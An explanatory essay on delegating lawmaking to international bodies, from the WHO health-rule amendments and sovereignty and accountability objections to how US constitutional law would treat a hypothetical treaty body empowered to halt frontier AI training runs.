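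| The rules contain provisions on health IDs, vaccine passports and a central medical database. | They do not establish or require global systems of this kind. |
| The amendments promote "solidarity" and "equitable access" to medical products. | This is correct. Both are aims of the amendments. |

Kennedy also complained that the WHO had failed to enforce its existing rules against China. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who helped draft the amendments, replied that Kennedy could not condemn the WHO both for having enforcement powers and for lacking them. The two complaints are compatible if Kennedy means that the WHO influences cooperative governments but cannot control secretive ones. They still contradict the claim that the WHO can order lockdowns.

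Some US states have passed laws to limit the WHO's influence. A 2024 Louisiana law declares that the WHO, the UN and the World Economic Forum (a private organization) have no jurisdiction in the state, and bars state and local agencies from enforcing these organizations' rules. A 2023 Florida law bars public bodies from adopting international health organizations' policies unless state law or an emergency order authorizes it.

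The Louisiana law denies the WHO a power it did not have. It also could not block a federal regulation based on a WHO decision, because federal law prevails over state law. In practice, it stops state officials from voluntarily following WHO guidance. Under the Supreme Court's rulings on federalism, Congress generally cannot order those officials to carry out a federal program, so a state's refusal to help could still make a federal rule harder to enforce.

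Critics have also tried to prevent the United States from rejoining the WHO. In *Congress Wants to Make America's WHO Exit Permanent*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, Terrell (2026) argues that Congress should stop a future administration from doing so. A statute could do that only until a later Congress repealed it.

### Pressure without a legal duty

The strongest version of the sovereignty objection, which is consistent with the text of the regulations, is that countries can face pressure to follow even non-binding provisions. In his video about the amendments, Kennedy acknowledged that many were not binding but argued that many countries would find them hard to resist in practice. Ayelet Berman, an expert on global health law who rejected the claim about lockdowns, told FactCheck.org that a government that ignored WHO recommendations could face international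 scrutiny and a political backlash.

Bradley and Kelley call the granting of nonbinding authority "soft delegation" and suggest that it can be as powerful as nonbinding law. When a body publishes advice or standards, other governments and domestic critics can judge a government against them. None of the American constitutional doctrines addresses this influence, because the advice has no legal force for a court to strike down.

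Advice can also gain force from a different treaty. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food standards body, issues non-binding standards. But Guzman and Landsidle point out that WTO rules presume a country's food safety measures are lawful if they follow these standards. A country that wants stricter rules has to justify them scientifically.

A government can keep the final legal authority to reject international standards and still face tariffs for using it. The European Union had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1995, the Codex commission voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards that treated several of the hormones as safe within certain limits. The WTO's appeals body ruled in 1998 that the EU had not supported its ban with an adequate assessment of the risks. The EU kept the ban, and the United States responded with tariffs on about $117 million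 of European goods a year.

Guzman and Landsidle would attribute much of this pressure to international politics rather than delegation. A country could leave the UN and still be criticized in the General Assembly. This is a good answer when other governments would have objected anyway, but it is less convincing when an international body supplies the standard those governments enforce. In the beef dispute, for example, the case against Europe would have been harder to make without the Codex vote.

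American officials have resisted even non-binding texts. Raw Story's *‘They are going to kill us’* (2026) reported in October that the United States was one of three countries to vote against a UN declaration on preparing for pandemics. Bartee's *Trump Administration Nukes United Nations ‘Pandemic Treaty’* (2026) lists national sovereignty among the administration's reasons for opposing the UN's pandemic plans.

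Countries do face pressure to follow international organizations' advice, but the pressure varies by country, and it did not prevent the border closures of early 2020. The United States had been providing about a fifth of the WHO's operating budget, so it had more influence over the organization than most members and could leave more easily. Countries that rely on international organizations for medicines or loans find it much harder to ignore their advice, even though they have the same legal right to do so.

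## Can voters still hold anyone responsible for the decision?

Voters may have no practical way to reward or punish the people who make decisions under a treaty, even if their country can leave it at any time. According to the accountability objection, voters lose some control at each link in the chain from them to the legislature, the government, the delegate and finally the international body, and have very little left by the end.

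*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, divides accountability into three parts: standards that decision-makers are expected to meet, information that lets the people they answer to judge whether they met those standards, and a way for those people to penalize failure. International bodies can fall short on any of the three.

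### Where the chain weakens

Suppose a worker in Ohio loses her job after the solvent council lowers its limit from 100 to 80. She can vote against her representative in Congress, but he never voted on the new limit and may not have been in office when Congress passed the statute. She can also vote against the president's party, but solvents will be one issue among dozens.

She also may not know what her government did. If the council negotiates in private, the American delegate could have argued for 80, opposed it, or traded his vote for a concession on something else. The Codex commission adopted its standards on beef hormones by secret ballot, so citizens could not check how their governments had voted. Secrecy sometimes has a purpose. The Security Council holds its most important negotiations in private, and in a later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane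 do not dispute that it might achieve less in public, because members would try to impress outside audiences instead of reaching agreement.

Majority voting creates a different problem. If the American delegate opposed 80 and lost, the worker cannot vote out anyone responsible. Her own government did what she wanted, and she cannot vote in the countries that outvoted it. A unanimity rule, like the one Germany obtained for CETA decisions, would solve this but risk deadlock.

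The body's expert staff may have settled much of the question before any delegate votes, as with the IEA Secretariat's emergency findings. Buchanan and Keohane point out that officials make many decisions inside national governments too, and that the public's influence on them can become "so attenuated as to be merely nominal". An international body adds more officials, who are even further removed from voters.

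Ministers can also use the international body as an excuse. Suppose a minister wants a strict limit but fears the reaction of factory owners. She can support the limit in the council, where few voters are watching, and then say at home that the treaty leaves her no choice. A compulsory domestic step doesn't prevent this, because she has no right to refuse to sign the order. Publishing her vote in the council would make the excuse much harder to use.

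### Dahl's doubt

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought these problems had no real solution. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he concluded that an international organization "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens of established democracies already have little control over their own country's foreign policy, and he expected them to have even less over an organization in which officials from many countries bargain. He wanted people to weigh this loss of democracy when deciding whether to join such organizations, but he did not conclude that countries should leave them.

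It is unclear what a democratic international body would look like. The economist James Tobin noted in *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* that member countries often differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies. If the solvent council gives each country one vote, a country of 1 million people has as much say as a country of 300 million. If it weights votes by population, a few large countries can outvote all the others, and a dictator might cast the votes of millions of people who never chose him.

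### Can international bodies make a country more democratic?

In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009) reply that critics idealize national politics and equate democracy with direct popular control. Democracies deliberately leave some decisions to courts and central banks, partly to keep small groups from capturing policy, to protect minorities, and to make better use of evidence. The three scholars argue that international bodies can serve the same purposes, although citizens may participate less as a result.

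Keohane and colleagues' main example is trade. Suppose a tariff costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and earns ten companies $15 million each. The country loses $50 million overall, but no household will campaign over $2, while all ten companies will lobby hard. Members of Congress traded votes for one another's tariffs, which led to the record Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. A 1934 law then let the president negotiate mutual reductions with other countries. American exporters now had a reason to lobby against tariffs at home, because lowering them was the way to open markets abroad, and the president answered to a broader public than any single member of Congress. They think the World Trade Organization and its predecessor strengthened this system.

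The solvent treaty might work similarly. A few manufacturers would gain a lot from a loose limit, while millions of people downstream would each face a small risk. A council manufacturers could not easily lobby might represent those people better than Congress does.

The best evidence on minorities comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued more than 8,000 judgments by 2009. The person suing had won about 80 percent of the time. On the use of evidence, the article cites the scientific assessments that created wide agreement on phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals.

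Keohane and colleagues do not defend every international body. They criticize the Security Council's asset freezes for punishing people without a fair hearing, and they accept that special interests can capture international bodies too. They also say it would be undemocratic for an expert body to override what an informed public had repeatedly chosen. They expect the benefits to be greatest when most members are well-functioning democracies and when each country has approved the arrangement through its own constitutional procedures. Their example of proper approval is Congress's 1994 vote to endorse membership of the World Trade Organization, which followed extensive public debate.

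#### The critics' answer

Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, object that this reply confuses good policy with democracy. Representation makes a government democratic, so a body that lowers tariffs or protects minorities may improve people's lives without giving them any more say. They also dispute the trade example. The 1934 law was an American statute that authorized agreements with one country at a time and was meant to help organized exporters. Consumers benefited later, as a by-product.

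They add that lobbyists try to influence whichever body holds power. Research they cite found that campaign contributions from banks influenced how members of Congress voted on funding for the International Monetary Fund. Other studies examined how governments used foreign aid to buy votes at the UN and the International Whaling Commission. Voters can remove a corrupt legislator, but most international bodies hold no elections.

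Their hardest point for Keohane and colleagues to answer is a dilemma. If national governments control their delegates, the international body can hardly restrain the interests that have captured those governments, but if the delegates are independent, voters cannot control them.

The dilemma has a partial way out, because different interests influence different governments. American solvent makers might control the American delegate and still lose the vote, since the other twenty-nine delegates answer to other people. But the restraint then comes from foreign governments, and the accountability objection is that American voters cannot hold those governments responsible.

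Gartzke and Naoi argue less convincingly when they treat any loss of representation as a loss of democracy that needs special justification, because an independent central bank would then count as such a loss too. Voters seem fairly comfortable with such institutions. Polls cited by Keohane and colleagues, some from 2001, found that people in rich democracies trusted courts, government agencies and the military more than legislatures. However, a national legislature can rewrite its central bank's powers without other countries' consent, which it cannot do with a treaty.

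### A standard short of democracy

Buchanan and Keohane accept that international bodies cannot be democratic in the way countries are, and ask what would give such a body a right to make rules anyway. They do not think the consent of governments is enough, because many governments do not represent their people and a weak country may have no realistic alternative to joining. But they presume that a body is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. Making members reaffirm the treaty periodically would be one way to test that consent.

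The body must also refrain from serious injustice, behave roughly as it says it does, and provide benefits that countries could not get without it. Outsiders need enough information to judge all this, and a way to challenge the body's goals and whom it answers to. The last requirement matters because a body can be highly accountable to the wrong people. In their example, the World Bank has long answered to its largest donors rather than to the people its projects affect.

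In their later article, Buchanan and Keohane apply these standards to the Security Council's decisions about military force.

| Standard | Their assessment of the Security Council |
|---|---|
| Avoiding serious injustice | It generally passes when the measures are under its own control. |
| Acting as it claims to | Mixed. It professed to protect human rights but did not stop mass killing in Rwanda and Bosnia. |
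| Providing a benefit | It passes. Research on peacekeeping finds modest but positive effects. |
| Transparency | Poor. Its most important negotiations are secret. |
| Accountability | Poor. No court can review its decisions, and permanent members seldom pay a price for a veto. |
| Ability to revise its goals | Better. It has given human rights more weight, but the veto seems fixed. |

They conclude that the Council is legitimate but highly flawed. Their standard is therefore undemanding, since a body can do badly on accountability and still pass. The Council might also have done worse on the first test if they had considered asset freezes like the one on Hani Youssef.

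The standard would still improve the solvent council. If the council published its river data, its reasons and each country's vote, the Ohio worker would have most of the information she needs, but she would have no way to penalize the other countries' delegates who outvoted her own.

### Repeal on paper and in practice

A common answer to the accountability objection is that voters can always elect a legislature that will repeal the statute. Michael Dorf, in *Dynamic Incorporation Of Foreign Law*, accepts this answer only in part, because practical barriers to repeal matter as well as legal ones.

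One of Dorf's examples is an American state whose tax code adopts the federal definition of income, including any later changes. The state's legislature can write its own definition at any time. But taxpayers would then have to calculate their income twice, and the state would have to train its staff in a separate set of rules, so the legislature has good reasons to keep the federal definition even when it dislikes a change Congress makes.

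A law can also give people a reason to defend it. The law professors Levinson and Sachs describe how Social Security, the American public pension program, has resisted cuts for decades because it mobilized the people who benefit from it, although Congress could legally repeal it. Something similar could happen with the solvent. Once a company had spent heavily to get its discharges down to 80, it would have reason to oppose a return to 100, because a competitor could then avoid that expense.

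Dorf thinks the problem is worst for international bodies, because countries get the full benefit of cooperation only if none of them can easily leave. In his view, a seat on the body can give a country's voters back only some of the influence they have lost.

#### The president's veto

In the United States, the president's veto is a further barrier to repeal. The justices debated this problem in *Learning Resources*, the 2026 case that struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, and Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, quotes a brief that set it out. A simple majority in Congress can give a president power, and he will usually be glad to sign the bill. If Congress later wants the power back, he can veto the repeal. If every member votes, granting the power takes 218 representatives and 51 senators, while overriding the veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators.

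In 2019, both houses of Congress voted to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared over the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him, and the emergency continued.

Justice Gorsuch wanted judges to hesitate before reading a doubtful statute as giving power to the president. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced, he contrasted Congress with someone who employs a private agent. The employer can withdraw the agent's authority if the agent goes too far, but once a court reads a statute as giving the president power, that power "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve".

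Justice Kavanaugh disagreed with Justice Gorsuch. According to Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court’s Rejection of Trump’s Tariffs*, Kavanaugh pointed out that Congress can also refuse to fund a program, reject the president's nominees, or bargain over other legislation. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also argues that Congress has several ways to resist a president who threatens a veto. The majority neither adopted nor rejected Gorsuch's argument. Dreeben suggests starting with how often, and how, Congress has recovered powers it gave away.

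For the solvent statute, much depends on whether the president or the council holds the power. If the president decides whether to apply each new limit, he has the motive that Gorsuch described. If the limits apply automatically, the council has the power, and a president who disliked its decisions would sign a repeal. But a president who liked them could veto the repeal, and 34 senators could then keep the council's limits in force by upholding the veto, even if majorities in both houses wanted the limits repealed.

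Kavanaugh's alternatives would only partly help Congress here. Congress could stop funding EPA's enforcement of the limit, but factories would still have a legal duty to meet it, and private groups might be able to sue if the statute allowed it. Gorsuch's argument is also limited because it applies only to unclear statutes.

### The case for binding oneself in advance

These laws are hard to escape, which has so far counted against them but can also be the reason for having one. Suppose that cutting discharges to 80 costs each of the thirty members 10 units of money, and that each country's cut is worth 1 unit to every member because the rivers cross borders.

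| What happens | Benefit to one country | Its cost | Net result for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirty cut | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| The other twenty-nine cut and it does not | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Nobody cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every country does better if all thirty cut than if none do. But each does better still if only the others cut, and if they all reason this way, none will. A promise that any country can drop when it becomes expensive will not reassure the others. Keohane and colleagues make the same argument about trade rules, which they describe as commitments countries make in advance so that they can cooperate for mutual benefit.

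A country is more tempted to break its promise in an emergency, because that is when keeping it is hardest and the other countries need it most. The IEA treaty guards against this during an oil shortage by requiring members to give notice before they withdraw.

People have long doubted that a sovereign can bind itself. Levinson (2011), writing about constitutions, traces this doubt to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who reasoned that whoever can repeal a law can free himself from it. Levinson finds this logic compelling but far from conclusive. Other countries can help hold a sovereign to its promises, since they can respond to a broken promise in ways that its own citizens cannot.

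Buchanan and Keohane proposed an arrangement of this kind for fragile democracies. An elected government would authorize a group of other democracies, in advance, to intervene with force if someone violently overthrew it. Any legitimate government could cancel the authorization at will, but people who had seized power could not. The agreement would define its triggers clearly, so that a guarantor who failed to act would damage its reputation more. Buchanan and Keohane admit that guarantors might break their promise anyway.

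The proposal treats leaving in normal times differently from leaving once the emergency has begun. Voters who could cancel the solvent treaty in any normal year would keep a good deal of control, even if they could not escape a limit the council had already adopted. They would have much less control if the treaty also made it hard to leave in normal years.

#### When voters could reasonably agree

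Voters have the best reason to accept such a commitment when their legislature has debated it openly, they know what will trigger it, and other countries would not cooperate without it. A short commitment that lapses unless the legislature renews it is also easier to accept than a permanent one. People who were too young to vote when it was adopted eventually get a say, and a president cannot keep it in force by vetoing a repeal.

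*Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* argues that putting something beyond the reach of ordinary majorities is easier to justify for individual rights and the democratic process than for economic policy or cultural traditions. A limit on the solvent is partly economic policy and partly protection from poison. Voters could more easily justify binding themselves to a ceiling that prevents serious harm than to whatever figure the council thinks best for the industry.

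The main risk is that the international body makes a mistake that nobody can correct in time. Buchanan and Keohane would require states to justify an intervention before it begins, and an independent body to check afterward whether the facts supported it and whether the states had acted as promised. The solvent council could do the same by publishing its river data before a new limit took effect and letting independent scientists review the results a year later. If they found that 100 units had been safe, voters in Ohio would have evidence to use against any politician who wanted to renew the commitment, though the factory might already have closed.

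## How would the objections apply to an international body that could halt AI training?

No international body has the power to halt AI training. Governments and companies proposed new institutions in 2026, but even the proposal that more than twenty governments endorsed includes no power to issue halt orders (decisions that a training run must stop or may not begin).

Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed that proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland published on 21 September. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. By 25 September, 26 countries supported the call, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but the United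 States and China did not. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Some companies would go further than these governments. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI wants an international organization to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

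The United States and China have also reached two agreements on AI, but neither creates a body that can make binding decisions. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

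*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligent AI. It would also impose a domestic ban, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The three objections would not apply to the bill itself, because Congress and a federal agency would make all the rules, but they could apply to an agreement that followed from it.

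### The most detailed draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers offer the text as an illustration, call its numbers best guesses, and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

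An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, though they could admit others. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of a Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work. The council would appoint the technical body's head, the Director-General, who would serve a four-year term but could be recalled. Neither country could appoint or recall a Director-General alone.

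The draft limits the number of elementary calculations, called floating-point operations, that a developer may use to train a model. Countries would have to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, so Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ on further training of models that predate the agreement.

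The draft addresses governments, not companies. Each country "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the limits. This is a promise of future action, much like the one in the UN Charter that the Supreme Court considered in *Medellin*. Under that precedent, the agreement alone would almost certainly not create a duty for an American company. Scher and colleagues expect countries to legislate, and cite the statute Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

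The objections would be strongest if Congress passed a statute that gave the international decisions legal force without any further domestic step. A hypothetical "halt statute" of this kind would make it a crime to exceed the training limit most recently set under the agreement, to disobey the technical body's order to pause a run, or to start a monitored run without the approvals the agreement requires.

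### Four powers

The halt statute would give legal force to four powers, and the lawmaking objection applies to them very differently.

| Power | Who uses it | Stated standard | What the US government could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban on runs above 10²⁴ | Congress, by enacting the figure | The figure itself | Amend or repeal the statute |
| Immediate change to the limits for 30 days | The Director-General | Inaction "poses a security risk" | Refuse to extend it, and perhaps veto it sooner |
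| Order to pause a run or a class of runs | The technical body | "Worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | Veto the order |
| Written approval before a monitored run starts | One American and one Chinese inspector | The run uses only approved techniques, but the inspectors may apparently refuse for other reasons | Nothing in Article IV, if the Chinese inspector refuses |

#### The fixed ban

If Congress wrote the figure of 10²⁴ into a statute, that would be static incorporation. The lawmaking objection would fail because Congress would have chosen the rule itself, which is all that even Justice Gorsuch requires. This follows from precedent, because Congress can pass the same law without any treaty.

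The practical weakness of a fixed ban is that better algorithms would allow more capable models to be trained within the same limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after one year a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs 3 × 10²⁴ today, and after two years it would match one that needs 9 × 10²⁴. A tenfold cut in the limit would therefore offset only about two years of progress. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, but that might not work, so someone needs the power to lower the limit.

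#### The Director-General's 30-day changes

The Director-General could change the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would need the Executive Council's approval to last beyond thirty days. The phrase "a security risk" is vague, and the draft sets no minimum for the threshold above which training is banned. He could cut it to 10²³ or, in principle, to a level that stopped almost all serious AI training.

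The agreement's purpose narrows this power somewhat. A court could read "a security risk" to mean a risk that training will lead to superintelligence, much as the justices read the word "sufficient" to limit the FCC in *Consumers' Research*. But whoever holds the power would still be deciding how much danger is acceptable, which is a larger choice than calculating a rate from costs and revenue.

#### Pause orders

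The technical body could pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed worrying capabilities or behavior. The pause would last until the body "deems it safe" to continue. This power has no deadline, unlike the Director-General's changes to the limits. But the United States could veto a pause order, because the order would be a decision of the technical body.

A pause order aimed at one company is more like a listing on a UN sanctions list than a general rule. The company would want to see the monitoring data and argue that the behavior was harmless, but Article IV does not provide for a hearing. American courts often let the government act in an emergency before giving the affected person a hearing, but they expect one at some point.

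#### The inspectors' approval

The power to block a training run by withholding written approval is the hardest of the four powers to defend. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve any monitored run at the training facility before it could start, and either could refuse or demand changes. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, but the text does not say that they must approve a run that meets this condition.

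A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company from training a model in California. The American veto might not help, because it covers the technical body's decisions, not those of an inspector representing China. In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court worried about people regulating their own competitors, and the United States and China are the main rivals in AI. Defenders could reply that an American inspector would have the same power over every monitored run in China, and that Congress knowingly accepted this exchange. That is a good reason for Congress to agree, but it gives courts no standard for deciding whether a refusal was lawful.

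### A cut in the limit during a training run

Suppose a company in California has approval from both inspectors for a training run of 9 × 10²³ operations, just below the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. It performs 10²² operations a day, which requires about 230 H100s working at half their maximum speed. After 50 days it has performed 5 × 10²³. The Director-General then learns that a new training method gets far more capability out of each operation, and he lowers the threshold to 10²³.

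#### Day 0

The run is at half the old limit and five times the new one. Article IV has no special rule for runs already in progress. The company could argue that its written approval still counts, but a country that discovers a run above the limit has to halt it, so the new limit probably applies to this run too. Under the halt statute, the company must stop that day. Its executives risk prison if they continue, even though no American official has decided anything.

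The constitutional case depends heavily on whether the United States can veto the cut immediately. One clause lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, and Scher and colleagues explain that even fast decisions must survive a veto. But under another clause, an urgent change remains in effect for thirty days, which would mean little if either country could cancel it within the hour. The drafters would need to settle which reading is correct.

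If an early veto is possible, a president who opposes the cut can end it almost at once. The company's training run then stays stopped only if the president accepts the cut, so voters know whom to hold responsible. If no veto is possible until day 30, an international official can stop American companies' training runs for a month even if every elected American official objects.

#### Days 1 to 29

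Within days, the company would probably ask a federal court to block enforcement while the case continued. The judge would consider the company's chances of winning, the harm to each side and the public interest. The company's harm would be losing a month on an expensive project. The government could answer that the harm would be irreversible if the Director-General is right about the danger, and judges tend to give that kind of national security claim considerable weight.

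A district court could rule within two weeks, and an emergency appeal might reach the Supreme Court before day 30. But emergency rulings usually decide only whether the company must obey while the case continues. A final ruling on whether the halt statute is constitutional would almost certainly take longer than the cut.

#### Day 30

The cut now lapses unless the United States and China both approve it. If they do, the company's run remains illegal, but an American official has taken part in the decision. This weakens the lawmaking objection, because the limit no longer depends only on the Director-General's judgment. The objection remains, though, because Congress did not choose the 10²³ limit and the American delegate needed China's agreement to keep it.

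If either country refuses, the ban's threshold returns to 10²⁴ operations. The company has 4 × 10²³ operations left, which will take 40 days, so it finishes on day 70 instead of day 40. It might have to wait longer, because Article IV requires the technical body's approval to resume a run that a country has halted for exceeding a limit. Article III also doesn't clearly stop the Director-General from announcing another 30-day cut on day 31.

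### Who could sue

A company ordered to halt a training run would have the clearest right to sue. American courts let people who face a credible threat of prosecution challenge a law before they are charged, and the company would have to choose between abandoning a valuable run and risking criminal charges. It would sue the federal officials who enforce the statute. The technical body would probably be immune, as international organizations often are in American courts.

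The government might argue on day 31 that the case was pointless because the cut had expired. Courts still hear such cases when the dispute was too short to litigate fully and the same person can reasonably expect to face it again. Thirty days is certainly too short, and a company that trains models near the limit could probably show that another cut might affect it, particularly if the Director-General had already made several. The case would therefore have a better chance of surviving than the lumber producers' challenge to the binational trade panels, which ended in a settlement.

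Other opponents would have more trouble establishing standing to sue. Shareholders would lose money, but courts normally expect the company to sue over such losses. Members of Congress who thought the Director-General had taken their power would probably lack standing too. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by members who said that a law letting the president cancel individual spending items had weakened their votes.

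People who wanted the government to enforce a cut might also sue. Under *Diggs v. Richardson*, private citizens could not enforce the agreement itself without legislation. If the halt statute let the public sue, a safety group would still have to show that the training run threatened its members in particular. In *NRDC v. EPA*, the plaintiffs could rely on the agency's own estimate of skin cancer risk to show such a threat. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, but that estimate covers AI development as a whole. Nobody has an accepted method for calculating how much one run in California adds to that risk.

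### How the American tests would apply

The table applies the main US tests to the Director-General's cut during its first thirty days. Where the table gives the basis as a prediction, no court has decided a closely similar case.

| Test | Probable result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agreement bind the company without a statute? (*Medellin*) | No. It tells countries to prohibit training, and does not address companies. | Precedent |
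| Could the president impose the cut alone? (*Medellin*) | No, if he relies only on the agreement. He needs a power from Congress or the Constitution. | Precedent |
| Does the statute adopt later changes? (*NRDC v. EPA*) | Yes, because the halt statute expressly covers the latest limit. A statute that only mentioned "the agreement" might not. | Precedent from one appeals court |
| Intelligible principle (*Consumers' Research*) | It could pass if a court reads "a security risk" narrowly. | Prediction, based on cases about federal agencies |
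| Private nondelegation (*Carter Coal*) | Uncertain. The Director-General is not a private citizen, but no American official may be able to stop him in time. | Prediction |
| Appointments Clause | The cut survives if the Justice Department is right that the clause covers only federal positions, and fails if Yoo is right. | Prediction |
| Treaty change without a Senate vote | A weak objection, because both houses passed the statute that binds the company. | Prediction |
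| Major questions doctrine | It passes. The cut has enormous economic effects, but Congress authorized it in clear words. | Mostly precedent |

An early veto would improve the government's position on several of these tests. An American delegate who could block a cut on day 0 would have power similar to the health secretary's in *Braidwood*. But the secretary had also validly appointed the task force's members, whereas the United States and China would choose the Director-General together, a method of appointment the Constitution does not provide for. If the Director-General counts as an officer, a veto would not make his appointment valid.

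The major questions doctrine would become a serious obstacle if a president tried to enforce the cut without the halt statute. IEEPA, the emergency statute in *Learning Resources*, lets presidents block or prohibit some transactions involving foreign property, but an American company training its own model on American chips may not be making any such transaction. The justices who apply the doctrine would probably not find enough authority in another statute's general reference to national security.

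### How individual justices might approach it

No justice has written about a statute like this one, so any claim about how the justices would vote is a prediction based on what they have written about domestic agencies, sex offenders and tariffs.

The halt statute has its best chance of being upheld under Justice Kagan's opinion in *Consumers' Research*. She would look for a general policy and limits on the power, and the statute has a policy of preventing superintelligence and a power that covers emergencies and lasts thirty days. But her test requires more guidance as the power grows, and a power to stop the most advanced work in a major industry would need a good deal of guidance. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson joined her opinion. Jackson also doubts that the Constitution forbids all delegation outside the government, so she might be the least troubled by a foreign decision-maker.

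Gorsuch would very likely vote to strike down the Director-General's power. An engineer can check whether a training run has passed 10²³ operations, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier AI development can be verified and independently audited. But choosing 10²³ over 10²⁴ depends on how much risk people should accept in return for better AI, and Gorsuch thinks Congress must make choices like that when the resulting rules control private conduct.

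Thomas would probably reach the same result by different reasoning. People could go to prison under the halt statute for what they do with their own computers in California, so the statute falls within what he calls core legislative power. If it only restricted imports of AI chips, he might let Congress leave the decision to the president.

Kavanaugh's vote is harder to predict. He favors giving presidents wide latitude in national security and foreign policy, and *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur 2026) describes AI as central to both. A halt agreed with China is part of foreign policy. But Kavanaugh favors this latitude because the president has constitutional powers of his own, and he distrusts officials whom a president cannot freely dismiss. A president would need China's consent to dismiss the Director-General. An immediate veto might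 matter more to Kavanaugh than to any other justice, because it would return the final decision to the president.

Chief Justice Roberts joined both Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* and Kagan's majority in *Consumers' Research*, so his vote could depend on how narrowly a court could read the Director-General's power. Justice Barrett also joined the majority in *Consumers' Research*, and the clear wording of the halt statute would satisfy her approach to major questions. Justice Alito joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Consumers' Research*, but he agreed with Kavanaugh in *Learning Resources* that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He might accept that Congress clearly granted the power and still conclude that Congress had delegated too much power.

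A refusal by the Chinese inspector would face more opposition than the Director-General's cut. Kagan's approach requires a standard for judging whether the decision-maker has obeyed Congress, and Article IV sets no standard for a refusal. Kavanaugh's approach requires presidential control, and the president has no control over a Chinese official. A defender could argue from *Sharpnack* that Congress merely attached a consequence to a foreign government's act, but that argument is harder to sustain when the inspector's only task is to decide whether a particular company may proceed. Courts would probably strike down the approval rule.

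### Would the United States have given up sovereignty?

Congress could repeal the halt statute, so the country would keep final authority over its own law, but it would lose much more freedom to act. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI. They also want countries to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100s or their equivalent into declared facilities within 120 days, partly so that other countries could disable the chips more easily if a member persistently broke the rules. If the United States ignored the cut, other countries could therefore go beyond diplomatic protest.

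Foreign inspectors would also work inside American data centers. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government would lose some control over its own territory even if the inspectors approved every training run.

Leaving the agreement would not help the company in time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He bases the period on how fast an outside country could catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. If the president gave notice on day 0, the 30-day cut would expire three months before the United States could leave. Four months is much shorter than the twelve months in the IEA treaty, and Finke finds that about 28 percent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements are shorter still. He warns that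 members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

American voters would be in a better position than they were with the solvent council, where twenty-nine countries could outvote their delegate. They could hold the president responsible for helping to choose the Director-General and for approving or rejecting the cut on day 30. Their main difficulty would be that evidence about a dangerous training method might itself be dangerous to publish, so they might have to judge a halt without seeing the reasons for it.

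### Claims about speech and property

The company might also claim that writing and training a model is speech, or that the government owes it compensation for idle chips and a ruined training run. Researchers would have a stronger speech claim against the draft's restrictions on AI research, since they could face penalties for work they publish. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could move privately owned chips to monitored facilities by using its power to take property for public purposes, as long as it paid the owners.

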